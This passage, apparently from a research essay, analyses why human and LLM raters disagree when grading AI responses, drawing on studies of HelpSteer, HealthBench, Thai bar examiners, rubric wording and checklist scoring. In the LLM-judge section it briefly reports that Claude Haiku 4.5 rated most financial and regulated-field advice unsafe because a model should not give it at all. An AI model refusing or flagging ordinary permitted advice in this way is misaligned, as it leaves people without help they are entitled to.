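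Bai and colleagues later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. The missing definition may not be the main cause of the low agreement, because the sample mixed helpfulness and harmfulness comparisons and the workers had been selected for the quality of their writing without a test of their labels.

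OpenAI gave more guidance to the people who rated InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. They also include an aggregation rule that usually puts truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception for an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, on a task that isn't high-stakes. Raters still have to decide what counts as "much", "slightly" and "high stakes".

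*HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from Nvidia, covers five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses. Only one person rated each response, so the data can't show whether raters agreed. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used at least three raters per response and described every score from 0 to 4. A response scores 4 for helpfulness if it is extremely helpful and matches the spirit of the prompt, 3 if it is mostly helpful and 2 if it is partially helpful. These levels differ mainly in their adverbs, so raters had to decide for themselves where the boundary between "mostly" and "partially" lay.

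The guidelines' worked examples are more specific than the score descriptions. In one example, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets a 3. A rater using only the score descriptions would be unlikely to deduct that point.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

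| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidance on edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But the team kept only the three closest ratings of up to five, and its contractor removed raters who often disagreed with the others. The final filter dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. About half of the ratings were left out of the dataset.

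Clearer guidance may have helped, but discarding discordant ratings raises agreement regardless of the guidelines. The last row shows this, because the final filter involved no new guidance. The filter used only helpfulness ratings, and kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which correlates closely with helpfulness. It rose by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

Raters agreed less on verbosity than on helpfulness, even though verbosity looks easier to judge. This may be partly because verbosity scores varied less, which raises chance agreement and so lowers kappa. Coherence is the extreme case, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. A lower kappa therefore doesn't show that a criterion is worded more vaguely.

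### Open requests, open criteria and taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, put the discarded samples back into HelpSteer2 and examined it alongside MultiPref. They counted a pair of responses as disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs were disputed. Kappa for HelpSteer2 was 0.389, far below the 0.791 in the table, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on the difference between two responses' scores, not on each score.

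They then sorted a sample of disputes from each dataset by hand into ten causes. A dispute can have several causes, so each percentage column below adds up to about 160%. The last column applies the distinction between gaps in the request, gaps in the criterion and differences between raters, and is not part of their taxonomy.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Where the gap may lie |
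|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Request |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Request or criterion |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Criterion or taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Criterion or taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Criterion or values |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% | Criterion |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Criterion or values |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Criterion or values |
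| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Missed errors, or criterion |

Raters disagreed about two responses to the open request "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a robust and scalable database server, and the other printed a database command prompt and waited. Both are valid interpretations, and a better definition of "helpful" wouldn't show which one the user meant. About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset involve an open request like this.

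Disagreements about verbosity are harder to classify. In one example, two responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. A rater who chose the shorter one may prefer short answers or may have assumed that the developer wanted them, and the recorded choice would be the same either way. A rule about length would correct a mistaken assumption but would only override a preference.

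Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual predilections, not mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of them. They have good evidence against carelessness as the explanation. Their data don't establish that predilections are the cause, however, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves and a vague instruction can produce the same choices as personal taste. The researchers' labels also agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6 on both datasets.

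Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label did not fix this. LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree, which can penalise a model for asking the user to clarify an open request.

### Observable and interpretive criteria

Some criteria leave raters more room to disagree than others. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a three-part scale from communication research. Manifest content is visible on the surface, like a word count. Latent pattern content can be well defined in writing and still leave reasonable doubt, as when people label an unclear image. Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark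 is sexist. Disagreement about sexism may be information worth keeping, whereas disagreement about a word count is an error to correct. Kraus and Kroll stress, however, that subjective tasks contain careless errors too.

A study of LLM judges partly fits this scale. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about responses to 56 requests concerning overt harms such as violence and crime, and to 300 concerning automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the judges for the English versions.

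| Criterion | Overt harm | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Safety | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Warnings | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Explanation | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 | 0.19 |

For overt harm, agreement is highest on refusal, which a judge can more or less see in the text, and lowest on cultural sensitivity. But agreement depends as much on the material being judged as on the criterion. The judges largely agreed on which responses to violent requests were safe, but on the safety of advice they agreed no more than expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it at all. The other judges mostly didn't use "safe" in that sense. The 0.40 for refusal has a different explanation. The judges gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, but almost no response refused,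 so they would have agreed nearly as often by chance.

These raters are models, so the figures don't show that people would disagree on the same criteria. The researchers' reading of one judge's explanations suggests that agreement on cultural sensitivity is low because the judge sometimes checked only whether cultural cues were present and sometimes checked for stereotyping.

A rubric author could raise agreement by telling every judge to check only for local names and currencies, but the criterion would then have little to do with sensitivity. Kraus and Kroll retell a case where this seems to have happened. Researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would accept.

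### Physicians and the HealthBench criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses specific criteria instead of a broad word. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether a response meets it. OpenAI checked its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The HealthBench paper attributes the physicians' disagreements to ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in specialty, risk tolerance and style, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

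Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to do so. Their data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The first model treats each verdict as a sum, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met":

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

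The physician effect, which captures how lenient each grader is, accounts for only 2.4% of the variance. The criterion effect accounts for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 15.8% reflects how often responses meet each criterion, which can differ widely even between two perfectly clear criteria, so it doesn't measure vagueness. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore fitted a second model to predict whether physicians would disagree. The criterion explained 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance in disagreement, or 6.9% in a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. The physicians' inferred specialties, the length of the text and numerical representations of its meaning predicted disagreement weakly or not at all. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is largely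 structural and that better rubrics alone won't raise it.

The criterion effect could be small even if vague wording caused every disagreement. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, so that 13% of physicians departed from the majority verdict in every case, two randomly chosen physicians would disagree in 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 22.6% of cases, almost exactly the observed rate. The choice of criterion would still explain none of the variance, because the criteria wouldn't differ in vagueness.

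The real criteria may resemble one another in this way. Three language models sorted the criteria's component requirements into factual, procedural and normative ones. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, meaning they call for a value judgement. Raters disagreed more on criteria with a larger normative share, but the effect was small. The models also agreed only moderately on which requirements were normative.

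Shares of variance can also make a useful difference look trivial when the outcome is yes or no. If 22.5% of cases are disputed and criteria explain 3.9% of the variance in whether a case is disputed, the standard deviation of the criteria's dispute rates is √(0.039 × 0.225 × 0.775), or about 8 percentage points. A criterion one standard deviation above the average would be disputed in about 31% of cases and one below it in about 14%, a difference that would help an author decide which criteria to revise.

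The residual holds everything the model leaves out, including lapses in attention, responses near a boundary, and the way a particular response interacts with a particular wording, so it doesn't identify a cause either. Exactly two graders judged 94.1% of the cases, so most disputes are one vote against one. Borgohain and Mariathas discuss these limits. Their data contain no rewritten criteria, so testing the claim about better rubrics requires an experiment. Other researchers have tried rewriting HealthBench criteria.

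Their most useful result concerns the request. For 8,526 cases, a separate group decision by physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the prompt.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

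The odds of a dispute (the disputed share divided by the undisputed share) rise from 0.15 to 0.39 when context is missing or phrasing is ambiguous. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, one physician may accept a reply that gives a general range, while another thinks it should ask for the weight first. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians may still agree that a good reply should say so. The 95% confidence interval for real medical uncertainty runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect remains possible.

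This result seems similar to the one for open requests in the preference data, but it separates missing information from hard questions more clearly. It is still a correlation. If prompts with missing context were also graded on different criteria, such as whether the reply seeks more information, the wording of those criteria could explain part of the gap. The uncertainty categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the authors take this as a sign that most of the disagreement would remain even with better prompts. As with the criteria, that percentage makes a doubling of the dispute rate look smaller than it is.

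### One missing citation and two score bands

HealthBench doesn't include the physicians' reasons for their verdicts. A much smaller study of the Thai bar examination includes examiners' reasons, which pinpoint a disagreement between them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners, labelled A, B and C, graded the same 15 essay answers. They worked from the question, a model answer and the Bar Council's official regulation. The researchers held no joint practice session because they wanted to preserve differences in interpretation.

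Under the regulation, the examiner judges whether the candidate's conclusion matches the model answer and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 point with unusable reasoning, 2 to 5 with some acceptable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning, 7 to 8 with good reasoning and 9 to 10 with very good reasoning. The regulation doesn't describe what separates these grades of reasoning.

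The gap appeared in three answers to a question about company directors. All three reached the correct conclusion but left out Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that the model answer relied on. The first discussed good faith and cited the general rule in Section 1023 but did not name the exception.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Three main LLM judges |
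|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.1 | 5.9 to 6.25 |

On the first answer, all three examiners accepted the conclusion as correct. Examiner A treated the missing citation as decisive and put the reasoning in the "unusable" band. Examiners B and C called the reasoning good, and B wrote that the point was implicit though not named. The three main LLM judges chose "acceptable", although their justifications identified the same omission and named the missing section. The raters therefore agreed on what the candidate had written but disagreed about how much to penalize the omission.

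The last row of the table is evidence that A is not simply a harsh marker. A averaged less than one point below B and C on the other 12 answers, but more than five points below them on these three. Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was 0.36 over all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three. For the question about directors alone it was −0.34, which means the examiners disagreed more than chance would predict.

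Akarajaradwong and colleagues say the regulation does not address this point, so it is underspecified in the terms used here. One added sentence could specify whether an answer that omits the decisive section can still count as well reasoned. Writing it would also require choosing a view of what good legal reasoning is, which would change what is evaluated as well as how.

The explanation is based on three answers, one question and one dissenting examiner. The 95% confidence interval for the overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also propose, as future work, a way to identify such cases before grading, which would be a stronger test than explaining a split after seeing the scores. C's 6.5 is also slightly puzzling because it falls between the bands for acceptable and good reasoning.

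The researchers then gave the same material to 26 LLM judges, including the three in the table. On the three disputed answers, 22 judges averaged 5 or more, close to B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.33, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. A developer who picks the judge that agrees most with the three examiners will therefore tend to get the majority's reading. The three main LLM judges reached an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, more than twice the examiners' alpha, but none of them reflected A's view.

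### What agreement data can show about causes

The same disagreement rate can arise in very different ways. The 22.5% in HealthBench could come from mild doubt in every case, with 13% of physicians in the minority each time, or from an even split in 45% of cases and unanimity in the rest. Vague wording throughout the rubric could plausibly explain mild doubt everywhere, whereas concentrated splits would suggest looking for a specific gap like the missing citation. Two graders per case aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. With five, votes of three to two would occur in about 13% of cases under mild doubt and 28% under concentrated splits.

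Researchers can measure how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness or passing mood only if the same person grades the same case twice. No physician in HealthBench did this, and adding more graders would not make up for it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade chatbots, rewriting the criteria can remove only part of the disagreement.

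Raters' written reasons help show whether they disagree about what the criterion means or about the facts, as the Thai examiners' reasons did. Letting raters mark both verdicts as reasonable would also reveal cases of rating indeterminacy. However, neither record shows that the wording caused the disagreement. Testing this for the Thai regulation would require adding the missing sentence and having comparable examiners grade the same answers with and without it.

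## Controlled experiments: telling a judge what to assess and how to score it

Testing a change of wording on examiners or physicians is expensive, and they may remember answers they have already graded. An LLM judge can score the same responses under many versions of a rubric. These experiments usually keep the human ratings fixed, so the results show which instructions bring the judge closer to one existing set of ratings.

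### Four levels of instruction

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They took eight datasets in which people had rated machine-written text on a total of 34 criteria. The texts included news summaries, chat replies, short stories and worked solutions to reasoning problems. Seven models, of which GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest, scored the same texts with different amounts of instruction. The table shows the levels of instruction for "logicality", a criterion from a dataset of stories called TheNextChapter.

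| Level | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Only the task and the story. The researchers use the story's predictability as its score. |
| Quality | An instruction to "evaluate the quality of the response" from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good) |
| Name | The same instruction and scale, plus the word "Logicality" under the heading "Rubrics" |
| Full rubric | The name, a definition (how far the story obeys common sense) and five score descriptions: 1 = "full of absurd things"; 2 = very absurd, with one or two sensible things; 3 = "roughly makes sense"; 4 = sensible apart from one or two things; 5 = fully in line with common sense |

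The name alone is ambiguous. A logical story could be one whose events follow from one another, or one that doesn't contradict itself. The definition instead makes common sense the standard, so a fairy tale with a consistent plot might lose points.

The level without a prompt uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model's predictions and needs no criterion. If perplexity matches human ratings as well as a prompted score does, the prompted judge may just be giving higher scores to text that resembles its training data.

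### What each step added

Murugadoss and colleagues compared the judges' scores with the human raters' scores using Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The table gives the average correlations over all criteria for the six models that received all three prompts.

| Judge | Quality | Name | Full rubric | Added by the name | Added by the full rubric |
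|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | +0.054 | +0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | +0.041 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | +0.050 | +0.018 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | +0.043 | −0.033 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | +0.038 | +0.058 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | −0.002 | +0.052 |

Naming the criterion helped every judge except Mistral. The definition and score descriptions mainly helped the two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral. They added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

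The scores in the "quality" column are surprisingly high. With that prompt, the judge gives each news summary a single overall score, which the researchers compared with human ratings for fluency, relevance and other criteria. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.414 without being told which criterion it was scoring. Most of its later agreement on specific criteria could therefore come from a general sense of which texts are good.

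The averages also hide differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Quality | Name | Full rubric | Added by the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 | +0.007 |
| TopicalChat (chat replies) | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.000 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 | +0.056 |
| TheNextChapter (stories) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 | +0.067 |
| ROSCOE (reasoning problems) | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 | +0.043 |

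The full rubric slightly lowered the correlation on the other three datasets. SummEval uses familiar criteria such as fluency and coherence, while the story datasets include less common ones such as surprise and empathy. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that detailed rubrics help most when a criterion goes beyond ordinary text quality.

The experiment can't show whether judges benefit more from being told what to assess or how to score it, because the last step adds a definition and score descriptions together. Separating the two effects would take two more prompts, one that adds only the definition and one that adds only the score descriptions. Even then the separation would be imperfect, because a judge that reads only the score descriptions for logicality still learns that it should assess absurdity.

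The steps also differ in smaller ways. The full rubric drops the labels "bad" and "very good" from the ends of the scale. In the longer prompts in Murugadoss and colleagues' preprint, the judge must base every decision on the rubric at the last two levels but not at the "quality" level, so the step that adds the criterion's name also adds an instruction. All three prompts end by asking for the "quality" of the response, which may pull the judge back towards an overall impression.

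### Why the full rubric added so little

Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo already shared the usual meaning of the criteria. If the model learned in training what people mean by "fluent", a definition of fluency adds nothing. This explanation fits the contrast between SummEval and the stories, and also the gains of the two small models if they learned less about what the criteria mean. But it fits badly with some other results, such as those for "insightfulness" and "metacognition". These are hardly everyday criteria, yet the full rubric lowered the average correlation from 0.444 to 0.339 on one and from 0.436 to 0.330 on the other.

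The instructions seem to have had some effect on the judges, although the perplexity results make it reasonable to worry that the judges largely ignored them. On fluency, predictability alone had a correlation of 0.430 with the human ratings, while the full rubric reached 0.312. Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to evaluate text, scored 0.333 by perplexity and 0.266 with the full rubric. But a judge that ignored the added text would have kept the same correlation apart from noise, and several correlations changed a good deal. Even GPT-4 Turbo, whose average hardly changed, fell from 0.365 to 0.318 on groundedness, which is whether a chat reply uses a fact it was given.

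A flat correlation also doesn't prove that the scores stayed the same, because a judge could change half its scores and end up equally far from the human ratings. A direct test would compare a judge's scores under one prompt with its scores under another, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The human raters may also have departed from their instructions. If they skimmed the definition of logicality and rated how much sense the plot made to them, a judge that followed the definition exactly would agree with them less than a judge given only the name. A fall in correlation could therefore mean that the judge was following the rubric more closely. The experiment can't rule this out, because the raters worked under one set of instructions and nobody checked whether they had followed it.

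I would expect all three to play some part, with shared meaning the best supported of them for familiar criteria.

Score descriptions are meant to establish which score a response deserves, but Pearson correlation, like rank correlation, ignores how generous a judge is overall. It would not detect an improvement if the descriptions corrected a judge that was too lenient or too harsh.

Some failures have nothing to do with the rubric's wording, because a judge that can't solve a problem can't tell whether someone else has solved it. On logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings. Llama 3 70B's had a correlation of 0.34, and it often rated wrong solutions "very good".

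### Examples, context and separate calls

Three studies from 2026 revisit these questions, but their judges are models from 2024 and 2025. TradeoffBench has a result for a newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, but it concerns an aggregation rule, so it doesn't show whether current judges still gain from definitions and score descriptions.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, concentrated on procedure. They used student essays written for three assignments, one argumentative and two about a text that the students had read. Human raters had scored each essay as a whole and also on four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. The other material came from InfoBench, where three experts had judged how well models followed instructions, both on a scale from 1 to 5 and through yes-or-no questions.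 (Checklists of such questions have experiments of their own.)

The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each scored the separate criteria in three ways:

- in one call, with all the criteria together
- in separate calls, with one criterion each
- in separate calls with an edited prompt, which added three scored examples and, where available, more context

The added context for the argumentative essays includes a rule that the judge should score an unfinished essay on the work the student completed.

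The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of response pairs that the judge and humans put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. The essay figures below are averages over the criteria for each assignment.

| Judge and material | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, edited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, argumentative essays | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
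| GPT-4o, first text-based assignment | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o, second text-based assignment | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, argumentative essays | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Llama, first text-based assignment | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Llama, second text-based assignment | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| Llama, instruction following | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

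The two judges gained from different changes. On the essays, separate calls alone did little for GPT-4o, but the edited prompt then raised its agreement with humans significantly on all 13 criteria. Llama gained mostly from the separate calls. Adding the edited prompt made it significantly better on two essay criteria and significantly worse on three, so an author who tested the edit only on GPT-4o would misjudge its effect on Llama.

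Asking each question in a separate call made by far the largest difference for both judges on instruction following. When the judges answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this kind of effect to confirmation bias, in which an early verdict influences later ones. Separate calls don't change any definition, so this is about the purest change of procedure in these experiments.

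The examples are harder to classify, because they may have clarified what "organisation" means or shown GPT-4o how strict these raters were and which features they rewarded. Either would raise agreement. The examples came from the dataset and included its human scores, whereas the original rubrics for the separate essay criteria had no examples. In the instruction-following task, the examples were answers to different questions from the ones the judge was scoring, and the edited prompt raised agreement by 0.007 for GPT-4o and lowered it by 0.019 for Llama. Because the examples and the context were added together, the results can't show which of them helped.

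Giving a judge more examples does not always improve its agreement with humans. The original rubrics for scoring an essay as a whole came with 10 to 18 examples. When the researchers cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with humans fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative essays but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the second text-based assignment. The examples for the argumentative essays included explanations of their scores, while those for the text-based assignment did not, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of examples. However, the rubrics also differed in other ways.

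### One idea of a good essay

The essays also provide evidence on whether a judge applies its own notion of quality. For the argumentative assignment, raters using the overall-score rubric are supposed to disregard spelling, punctuation and grammar. The rubric with separate criteria includes a conventions criterion for just those things. A judge that followed both rubrics would sometimes rank the same two essays differently under each.

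To compare the rankings, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better on the separate criteria only if it dominated the other. With the edited prompt, GPT-4o's two rankings had a tau of 0.839, compared with 0.591 for the human rankings. Huynh and colleagues interpret the high figure as a sign that the model had converged on a consistent understanding of essay quality, but it could equally mean that the model did not distinguish enough between the rubrics. Neither interpretation is certain, because different people supplied the two sets of human ratings while GPT-4o supplied both of its own, and because students who spell well may also tend to organise their essays well.

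On the overall scores for instruction following, GPT-4o also agreed more with the human raters when they agreed with each other. Its tau with the average human score was 0.792 where all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where two did and 0.220 where none did. The same pattern appeared for one essay assignment but not clearly for the other two. Better instructions for the judge can't do much where all three experts disagree, since there is no common score to match.

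This partly supports blaming the human ratings when a detailed rubric fails to help, but it doesn't show that the experts disregarded their instructions. They may have followed them carefully and disagreed because the response was a borderline case.

### Detailed prompts and small changes of wording

A detailed rubric might make a judge steadier without bringing it closer to people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested steadiness with a method from educational testing. Item response theory explains a student's answers by the student's ability and the properties of each question. Here the response under evaluation takes the place of the student, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that a version gives a response a score of at least k is

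P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the quality of the response, β_k is the threshold for score k and α says how sharply that version separates good responses from bad ones. A response exactly at the threshold has a probability of 0.5. With α = 2, a response one unit above it has a probability of 0.88.

Each prompt had four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. These changes shouldn't affect a verdict. The researchers fitted the model to each judge's scores and computed two figures. Responses that receive the same score can still differ in estimated quality, and prompt inconsistency measures how much the spread of those estimates varies between versions. The researchers accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between responses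 instead of uncertainty in the estimates. The researchers want this to be at least 0.70.

Choi and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt for TopicalChat and gave it to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original prompt, the judge scores a reply's engagingness by deciding whether it is "interesting or dull". The longer one lists signs of a low score, such as generic or boilerplate replies, and of a high score, such as useful information and thoughtful elaboration. Like the full rubrics of 2024, it adds detail about both what to assess and how to score it. It may also change what is assessed, since a joke can be engaging without containing useful information.

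The longer prompt made most judges more consistent on most criteria. On naturalness, prompt inconsistency fell from 0.28 to 0.10 for GPT-4o and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Llama 4 Maverick, but it rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout. Marginal reliability averaged 0.71 across the seven judges and five criteria with either prompt.

Choi and colleagues report further gains when the judge reasons step by step before scoring. GPT-4o's inconsistency on naturalness, for example, dropped to 0.01. But GPT-4o mini became less consistent on all five criteria, and its inconsistency on naturalness rose from 0.21 to 0.47.

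Adding detail to a prompt can also leave an existing fault uncorrected. The original TopicalChat prompt sets a scale of 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but its output format allows only 1 to 3. The longer prompt adds sentences about tone and boilerplate but keeps this contradiction, so the judge still has to guess which scale applies.

Changing the scale had a clearer effect on reliability than adding detail. With a 5-point scale instead of a 3-point one, marginal reliability reached at least 0.90 for every judge on these three criteria. Some of this gain is probably mechanical, because a finer scale gives the model more information about each response. A 7-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further.

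None of these figures involves human ratings. The researchers compared judges with people under the original prompts but did not report that comparison for the longer prompts. The study therefore supports writing detailed prompts if small edits keep changing the scores, but it does not show that the steadier scores are more accurate.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked how much of a verdict can be predicted without seeing the response.

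In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged the responses of four other models against the criteria in HealthBench. A separate classifier was then trained on its pass-or-fail verdicts, seeing only the text of each criterion. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would score 0.50. It also beat guessing on a set of research questions outside medicine.

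The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the paper reports the same figures, to three decimals, for cross-validation and a separate test set, on every measure and for all four models. Two independent tests would almost never agree that closely. The basic finding probably still holds, because simpler classifiers also did better than a baseline that always predicts the more common verdict.

A judge's verdicts can be predictable from the criteria even if it reads the responses carefully, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A fair judge will fail more responses on a criterion that demands a drug, a dose and a warning than on one that demands a polite reply. Consistent with this, the criteria that the judge marked as failed were longer on average.

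Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem and ran two further tests. In one, they kept the criterion fixed and had another model write one response that met it and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B judged both responses correctly in 37.7% of 493 cases and both incorrectly in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both the same verdict. About 60% of its individual verdicts were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Either this judge is weak at the task or some of the responses didn't meet or violate the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them by hand.

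The other test kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped as expected in 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. How strongly these low rates suggest that the judge ignores its instructions depends on what "reversed" means. If a criterion requires the response to recommend a vaccine and the reversed one requires it to advise against the vaccine, a response that never mentions vaccines fails both, so the judge is right to fail it both times.

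The verdicts are compatible with this reading. For Gemma's responses, the judge answered "fail" to both versions in 82.4% of cases and "pass" to both in only 0.8%. For Llama's, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%. The judge therefore seldom contradicted itself by passing a response on two opposed criteria. However, a habit of answering "fail" would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the reversed criterion to be a strict negation, so that every response meets exactly one of the two, as with "mentions the vaccine" and "does not mention the vaccine".

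## Checklist experiments: replacing a broad criterion with yes-or-no questions

Even with a description of every score, a judge must turn everything it notices about a response into one number. With a checklist, the judge first answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and the score is based on those answers.

### From "helpful" to five questions

An author can turn a broad criterion into a checklist in five steps:

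1. Split the criterion into parts. For the campus replies, "helpful" could cover the choice of routes, their cost, a recommendation, length and accuracy.
2. Write questions that each test one thing, with "yes" always counting in the reply's favour. "Is it short and accurate?" has no good answer for a short reply that contains a mistake.
3. Fix the questions and their weights before seeing any responses. An author who has already read the replies may write questions that suit the one they like.
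4. Answer every question for every response.
5. Combine the answers with a rule chosen in advance, such as the share of "yes" answers.

The table applies these steps to the two replies. The author has students on tight budgets in mind and counts cost double. Suppose the university's travel page confirms the routes in both replies.

| Question | Weight | Two-option reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
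| Does the reply name two or more ways to travel? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Does it state what at least one way to travel costs? | 2 | Yes | No |
| Does it recommend exactly one way to travel? | 1 | No | Yes |
| Is it 12 words long or shorter? | 1 | No | Yes |
| According to the university's travel page, is every way it names available today? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

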